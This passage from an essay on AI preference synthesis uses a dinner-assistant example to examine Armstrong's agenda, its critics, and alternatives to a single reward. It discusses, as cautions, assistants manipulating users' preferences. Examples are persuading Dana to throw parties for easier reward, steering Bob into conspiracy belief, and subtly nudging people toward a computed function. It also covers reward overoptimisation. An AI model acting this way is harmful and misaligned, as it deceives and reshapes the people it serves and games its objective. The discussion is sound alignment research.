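For identity preferences, Armstrong suggests something like a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever score is lower. With equal weights, the version he sketches is

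(C·e^(−C) + F·e^(−F)) / (e^(−C) + e^(−F)).

Ten evenings with her sister give C = 0 and F = 11, so the result is almost 0. Five evenings of each give C = 5 and F = 5.5, so the result is 5.19, the highest available. The formula needs some repair, though, because if C stays at 5 while F rises from 6 to 8, the result falls from 5.27 to 5.14. Dana would then count as worse off because she enjoyed her sister's visits more. Another smooth minimum, −log(e^(−C) + e^(−F)), doesn't have this fault.

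Any smooth minimum also has to break one of Harsanyi's conditions. A coin toss that decides whether Dana spends all ten evenings cooking or all ten with her sister gives her C = 5 and F = 5.5 on average, the same as five evenings of each. The coin toss and the even split are equally good when judged on either concern alone, but Dana would much rather have the even split. Her preference seems sensible, and it is a good reason not to apply Harsanyi's theorem to everything a person wants.

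People can be wrong about their identity preferences. In the toy model, a second robot joins the first. When asked in advance, the first robot says it doesn't care which of them sorts the objects. But halfway through the job, it cares a great deal about its own contribution until it has caught up with the other robot, then stops caring. If the robot has a meta-preference for being judged by what it will actually want later, the synthesis can correct its mistaken forecast. Similarly, Dana might expect not to mind who cooks during her sister's visit, but be quite annoyed by Wednesday that she hasn't had a turn.

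The line between the two kinds of preference is blurry. For example, Armstrong wants to understand black holes himself, and he separately wants some human being to understand them. He distinguishes the two kinds mainly as a precaution, so that the default method doesn't sacrifice part of a person's identity for a small gain elsewhere. Strong meta-preferences can override this distinction.

### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

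Dana may think that she ought to care more about her health. Armstrong treats this meta-preference as an instruction about weights. Suppose it doubles the weight of health after range normalisation. The totals become 1 for takeaway, 1.73 for cooking and 2 for soup, so the assistant heats up the soup. A weaker meta-preference might not change the choice, since health needs at least 1.2 times its normal weight before soup overtakes cooking.

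The robot has two meta-preferences of this kind. The first, with a weight of 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. It moves each weight by 1 towards equality, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. The second, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. The two preferences about the conveyor belt have weights of 2 and 1, so it removes both, along with the unexplained liking for bleggs on the belt. Meta-preferences act on the weights and not on the final scores, so the belt preferences were removed even though they had produced penalties as large as 4.44.

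Some meta-preferences concern the method of synthesis. The robot, for example, wants uncertain preferences to count for less, so it subtracts from each weight a measure of how much its answers varied. Armstrong carries out the synthesis with and without this change and mixes the results. Someone outside the robot has to choose how much weight the default method gets in the mixture. Armstrong allows rules about how the parts combine, such as "simple preferences should get extra weight", but not rules that dictate the outcome, such as "the result should be simple".

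Meta-preferences could easily become circular. Suppose Dana wants any preference that she holds calmly to count double, and she holds this one calmly. If it applied to itself, its weight would go from 1 to 2, then to 4 and 8, until it outweighed all her other preferences. Armstrong prevents this by putting meta-preferences in order and letting each one refer only to preferences below it. Dana's rule could then double the weight of her calm wish for a healthy dinner, but not its own weight. This leaves out preferences that are essentially about themselves, which he lists as an unsolved problem.

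The synthesis starts at the top of the order and works down, and this direction can change the result. Suppose Dana wants health to count double, but she picked up that wish from magazines and also wants to disregard any such wish that came from them. The assistant cancels the doubling before it has any effect, and cooking wins. If it worked from the bottom up, it would double the weight of health first, and soup would win. But a higher preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. Armstrong says a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

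Charlie Steiner trusts this part of the procedure less with each level it adds. He points out that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Dana might say that health should always come first, without thinking of her birthday. Working from the top lets statements like this influence everything below them, although people have much less practice with them than with choosing dinner. Armstrong's weights limit the damage only if the machine can tell that Dana doesn't mean "always" literally.

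Steiner thinks the procedure needs so many levels because it has no overall model of the person to keep it consistent. It uses a series of brief questions, each asked without memory of the others, and relies on people's own principles to fit the answers together. He would prefer to learn more about modelling people before settling the design, as an engineer would study steel and water before designing a dam. He also suspects that large models and plenty of computing power would do better than a list of hand-designed parts. He cites Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

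When an interviewer raised Sutton's argument, Armstrong answered that it applies to tasks such as winning games and classifying images, where researchers can check the result against what they wanted. Nobody has an independent record of Dana's true utility function, so no amount of data can show whether a synthesis has simplified her preferences too much. He therefore adds some restrictions by hand, mainly to avoid disasters. His reply is a good answer to the idea that computing power alone could choose k or decide how far to simplify. But it doesn't answer Steiner's objection about meta-preferences, because a machine that misreads what Dana says about her own values will apply the mistake to everything else she wants.

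## Judging the result, and when to stop short of a single reward

With no record of Dana's true utility function to compare the synthesis with, the engineer can only look for signs that it is wrong.

### What each check can show

The easiest check is to predict choices that weren't used in the synthesis. The reward and the planner together should predict how often Dana will eat at the café once it opens. If the prediction is far off, at least one of them is wrong. An accurate prediction is weaker evidence that both are right, because the mirror-image account would have predicted the same visits.

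The engineer can also repeat the synthesis with different arbitrary choices and see whether the answer changes. Armstrong hopes that these choices won't matter much. For each of the four ways of putting taste and health on one scale, she can express each dinner's total as a share of the best total under that method. Takeaway never falls below 83 per cent. Cooking wins or ties under three of the four methods but falls to 60 per cent under raw addition. An engineer who wants to avoid a large error under any method would therefore choose takeaway, while one who rejects raw addition as indefensible would choose cooking. So the result of the check depends on which variations she considers reasonable. The check also can't reveal an omission that all the methods share, such as Dana's wish to see her sister.

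Armstrong guards against disasters by including very general preferences in the synthesis. If a machine extended someone's preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth badly enough, they might together imply that everyone should die. A strong preference against killing everyone would counteract this. In a weighted sum, though, many small gains can outweigh one strong objection. If Dana's wish never to be deceived about her food has a weight of 20, and a false label on the takeaway would add 1 point to each of thirty other preferences, the sum favours the false label. The engineer can prevent this by keeping a few general preferences out of the sum and rejecting any result that violates them.

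Armstrong suggests something similar for worries that don't fit the format of a partial preference. One is the "siren world", which looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it because a machine selected it for that. Designers could write down a few criteria for such worries and check the finished function against them. He also thinks a final judge is a sensible precaution, especially if an error would do more harm than perfection would do good.

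All these checks test whether the reward is faithful to Dana, not whether it is good. Armstrong's synthesis corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs. For example, it changes "trees can think, so protect them" to "if trees could think, protect them". But he accepts that the synthesis for a bigoted or selfish person will be bigoted or selfish. A judge who rejects it for that reason is applying her own values, and Armstrong asks designers to be aware when they do this.

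### Why a person may reject the right answer

The engineer can show Dana the result and ask whether it describes her. Dana may notice mistakes that nobody else could. But Armstrong expects that when a machine tells someone what she really prefers, she will almost inevitably disagree. People tend to reject values that others impose on them, even when they don't object to the content.

The engineer can't easily treat this as one more preference, because it refers to the synthesis itself. If she adds "reject whatever function a machine computes for me" to the list and computes a new function, Dana has the same reason to reject the new one.

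Some preferences that refer to their own weight cause less trouble. Suppose Dana holds a rule that every simple rule should lose as much weight as this one has. The rule is itself simple and starts with a weight of 1, so its final weight w must satisfy w = 1 − w, which gives w = 0.5. An all-or-nothing version has no consistent answer, because the rule cancels itself if it counts, and nothing cancels it if it doesn't. Armstrong thinks researchers can probably solve formal puzzles like this. He worries more about people's ordinary dislike of being told what they want.

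He suggests that the machine draft a function and refine it with the person. He also raises the possibility that the machine might subtly manipulate her preferences towards the function if designers are confident it is safe. A reader objected that people should be free to change the function and learn from the results, and that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. The reader seems right, because a machine that could talk Dana into accepting one function could also talk her into accepting others, so her agreement would no longer be evidence for any of them.

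The engineer would learn more from comparisons than from a yes or no. The engineer could show Dana several unlabelled accounts of herself, including the synthesis, a version that counts health double, and the mirror image. If Dana dislikes them all equally, she may be objecting to being summarised. If she keeps choosing the same one, its content probably matters to her. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made, so the engineer should repeat the comparison on another day and in a different order.

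### Would a rough version still avoid disaster?

Nobody could carry out the full synthesis, which involves millions of partial preferences that the person has never had reason to form. Armstrong accepts that the version a real machine could compute, V, would probably differ from the ideal result, U, by many formal measures. He still argues that a world in which a machine maximised V would rank highly by U.

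Armstrong imagines a machine that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. We can tell that most people don't want total loneliness, so a very intelligent machine should be able to tell too. He finds it hard to think of a failure that we would recognise as contrary to U but such a machine would not. He adds that arguments of this type should be treated with care.

A reader pointed out that the argument works only if the machine's intelligence contributes to the synthesis. An engineer who computes V once and installs it in a separate machine doesn't get that benefit. Armstrong agreed that the machine would need the definition of U, a way of connecting its terms to the world, and valid ways of approximating it. His argument also assumes that the definition captures what people care about, and that people could recognise any serious failure.

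The opposing argument rests on Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. When errors are ordinary, searching harder for the best option still helps, though less than it appears to. Suppose the true values of dinners and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dinner's true value is then, on average, half its estimate. The best-looking of 10 dinners has an estimate of about 2.2 and a true value of 1.1, while the best-looking of a million has an estimate of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. But if a few errors are enormous and vary widely in size, choosing the highest estimate mostly selects for the largest error, and the chosen dinner may be no better than one picked at random.

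Leaving something out is worse. Suppose the assistant also plans Dana's ten free hours a week. Spending h hours on dinners is worth √h to her, and spending the rest with her sister is worth √(10 − h), but the synthesised reward leaves out the time with her sister. Dana starts with one hour on dinners, for a total of 1 + 3 = 4. As the assistant raises this to five hours, the total rises to 4.47. The reward it maximises keeps rising after that, so the assistant continues to ten hours, where the total is 3.16 and Dana is worse off than when she started. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found a similar rise and fall when they trained language models on an imperfect learned reward and scored the results with another model that stood in for the true reward.

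The dispute depends partly on what the machine maximises. If V is fixed, the machine has no reason to act on the information that Dana misses her sister, but if V is only its current estimate of U, that information changes its goal. Even a little uncertainty can help. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to the possibility that hours with her sister count as much as they really do, it maximises √h + 0.5√(10 − h) and stops at eight hours, where Dana's true total is 4.24. If it assigns a probability of only 0.1, it stops at 9.9 hours, with a total of 3.46. If it leaves that possibility out entirely, uncertainty about everything else doesn't help.

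The other issue is how far the machine moves from the situations in which V was accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) studied estimated rewards that correlate with the true one under ordinary behaviour. They proved a lower limit on the true reward a new policy earns, which weakens as the policy departs from that behaviour. Researchers could test the dispute directly by giving language models known priorities, as Abels and colleagues did in 2026, synthesising a reward from the models' answers, and then optimising it increasingly hard. If Armstrong is right, the score on the known priorities would never collapse. At present, his argument is persuasive for gross disasters that nearly everyone would name, provided the machine is aiming at U, but much less so for the gradual loss of something nobody thought to mention.

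### The case against a single reward

These checks assume that one reward function is the right kind of answer. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is evidence of those reasons and values. Knowing that Dana prefers cooking doesn't tell us whether she cares about health, thrift or being a good host, and each would lead her to choose differently at a new restaurant.

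*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and generosity. She then weighs these standards against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and acts. Armstrong's synthesis also starts from separate concerns, but it always finishes the weighing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, so a function that ranks everything would be at best an approximation.

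People usually defend utility functions by arguing that anyone without one can be exploited, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley and others have pointed out that such a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose Dana can't rank an evening of cooking against an evening with her sister, but prefers cooking with a pudding to cooking without one. She starts with the pudding, swaps that evening for one with her sister, and then swaps again for cooking without the pudding. She had no objection to either swap, but she ends up with a worse evening than the one she started with. Thornley's rule would have her refuse the second swap, but to follow it she has to remember which options she has turned down.

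The stability Armstrong wants from a utility function is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that rationality requires one. One reader of his research agenda wasn't convinced that a utility function was the right form but was persuaded that some formal process of synthesis was necessary.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts a single reward for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Choosing tonight's dinner is probably such a task. A single reward is harder to justify when an assistant works across many parts of a person's life. Giving the assistant a separate reward for each context doesn't solve this if it still adds the rewards up. If Dana can put her assistant into "diet" or "party" mode, and party requests are easier to satisfy, the assistant gets more total reward by persuading her to throw parties.

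One remedy, which builds on Thornley's work, lets the assistant compare only courses of action in which Dana switches modes at the same times. The assistant could then rank two ways of running a party, but it would have no preference between a week of parties and a week of dieting, so it would have no steady motive to push her towards either. Researchers don't yet know how to build this into large systems.

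### The rational agent beneath the mistakes

Many economists hope to recover a person's real preferences by removing her mistakes, a method known as preference purification. They ask what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economists explain the faults in the shell but never how the agent inside reaches its preferences.

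One of their examples is close to Dana's case. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day when someone chooses seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But this shows only that the two choices are inconsistent, not whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

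Infante and colleagues test the idea of purification by imagining Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect knowledge, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take the one in front without any error in reasoning. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and there is no purified preference to find.

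They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. The mistaken Dana is a similar case, since correcting her belief about the grocer doesn't require an inner agent. The tempted Dana is a much harder case, since she could know everything about heartburn and still choose differently in the evening than in the morning. The critique is therefore a strong objection to an engineer who calls one of these choices her true preference. It is a weaker objection to Armstrong, who says openly that he is constructing an answer, but he still has to justify the construction.

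Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, while defenders of purification have mostly replied that they need no inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above*, for example, distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together) and argues that purification needs only the second. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they had criticised, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked.

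The structural defence avoids the odd psychology, but it may not give the engineer an answer, because Dana's attitudes would fit together whether she always chose takeaway or always chose to cook. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches by whether they rely on consumer sovereignty or on the principle that a person's welfare ranking should not depend on context. The engineer can't fully satisfy both, because respecting every choice makes the ranking change with the time of day, and insisting on one ranking means overruling some of Dana's choices.

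### When the assistant changes the person

Dana's preferences may also change over months, perhaps because of the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food, and it can't obey both requests.

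They write the person's state of mind at time t as θ_t, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, and let each state have its own reward function. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to all the states of mind she could reach. One apparently fair solution is to score each moment by how she feels about it at the time:

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1).

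They illustrate what can go wrong with the example of Bob, whose assistant can expose him to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, exposing him at each of H steps scores 100(H − 2), so an assistant that maximises the total score converts him whenever H is more than 2. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

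Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences removes that incentive but creates another. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the assistant, it will keep giving him conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot that learned what Charlie wanted at the start might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking he would otherwise have questioned.

Suppose the same numbers instead describe cooking lessons. Dana hates the first one, but it turns her into someone who loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the influence seem desirable even though the mathematics is the same, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. They compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the assistant should do nothing in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic,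 because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

Armstrong avoids part of the difficulty by having the synthesis represent someone's preferences at one moment or over a short period. A very short period gives too much weight to passing urges, and a longer one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Tying the synthesis to a particular time also makes it harder to accommodate people who want their values to grow. Some growth is learning, as when Dana discovers that she likes fennel, and an assistant can allow for that by asking what she would want if she knew more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that this doesn't help when someone's values change without their learning anything, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

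### Keeping only the comparisons that hold up

Economists can stop short of a complete ranking. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say roughly that x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. They describe P* as the most discerning welfare measure that never overrules a choice.

Their ranking can't be circular, as long as the person always chooses something. Suppose takeaway P* cooking, cooking P* soup and soup P* takeaway, and Dana is offered all three. She can't choose cooking because takeaway is available, or soup because cooking is, or takeaway because soup is. She would have to choose nothing, so at least one of the three comparisons must be false.

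At any hour, Dana sometimes picks takeaway and sometimes cooking, so a strict reading of "never" would leave the two unranked even for the steady Dana. The engineer could instead count the dinner she picks more than half the time at each hour as her choice. The steady Dana usually picks takeaway in both the evening and the morning, so it ranks above cooking. The tempted Dana usually picks takeaway in the evening and cooking in the morning, so the two stay unranked. If she rejects the diet shake whenever another dinner is available, the assistant can rule it out, but it still can't choose between takeaway and cooking.

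To get more comparisons, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding "suspect" choices, which are made in conditions that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her decisions. Cooking ranks higher if the engineer discards Dana's evening choices because hunger clouds her judgement, but takeaway ranks higher if the engineer discards the morning choices because Dana has just eaten breakfast and can't imagine being hungry. The engineer is therefore making a normative assumption again, though at least she can see exactly where she made it.

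*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach because it respects choices directly, without unverifiable assumptions about the aims behind them. But a mistake that a person makes in every condition then counts as good for her, so a daily smoker who wishes she didn't smoke would count as better off with the cigarette. The ranking also compares fewer options as evidence accumulates, because each new condition can only remove comparisons.

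### Keeping several rewards

The engineer can instead keep a separate reward for each plausible model of Dana and assign each model a probability. If Dana is steady, takeaway is worth 0.85 more than cooking. If she is tempted, cooking is worth 3.65 more before discounting. An assistant that maximises expected reward should cook once the probability that she is tempted passes 0.85/(0.85 + 3.65), or about 19 per cent. This comparison requires both rewards to be on the same scale, which is the same problem as combining taste and health.

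Such an average is itself a single reward, but this approach is distinctive because it gives the assistant a reason to find out more. If the two accounts are equally likely, cooking is worth 1.4 more than takeaway on average. If the assistant knew which account was true, it would gain 3.65 over takeaway half the time and lose nothing the other half, an average of about 1.8. An answer is therefore worth about 0.4 points an evening. At a 1 per cent probability of temptation, an answer is worth less than 0.04, and a small penalty for bothering her would stop the assistant from asking. The method is therefore safest while the assistant is still unsure, and the assistant can become confidently wrong if none of the rewards it considers describes her.

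### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a larger change, in which an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A general assistant would aim to behave as a good assistant does. It would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and help her think through options she can't compare, without pretending to know which is better. It would also let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Chatbot developers already do something like this when they ask people which answer is more helpful or less harmful, since those people are judging by a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

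Dana and the engineer could agree on some rules for the household without knowing which Dana she is. The assistant must tell her when the grocer is open, never mislabel food, and keep to a dinner she chose in the morning unless she cancels it by noon. The rules also limit how hard the assistant optimises, and someone can check whether it followed them.

But standards can conflict just as preferences do. A good assistant respects Dana's autonomy, and it also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. These principles conflict when she asks for takeaway at eight in the evening after choosing pasta that morning. The noon rule resolves this only because somebody decided in advance to favour morning choices. People may also disagree about the rules, in which case the proposal allows a machine to follow norms they would hypothetically have agreed on, but to predict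 those norms, it would have to infer what people want.

An assistant that follows these norms would still have to learn Dana's tastes, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges. It would use the preferences it inferred to guide its help, but wouldn't maximise them regardless of the consequences. For tonight's dinner, a rough single reward may be good enough, since Dana can complain tomorrow and the engineer can adjust it. If the assistant could change what Dana wants, or do something she couldn't undo, the engineer has good reason to leave options unranked where Dana hasn't ranked them, and to let her decide.
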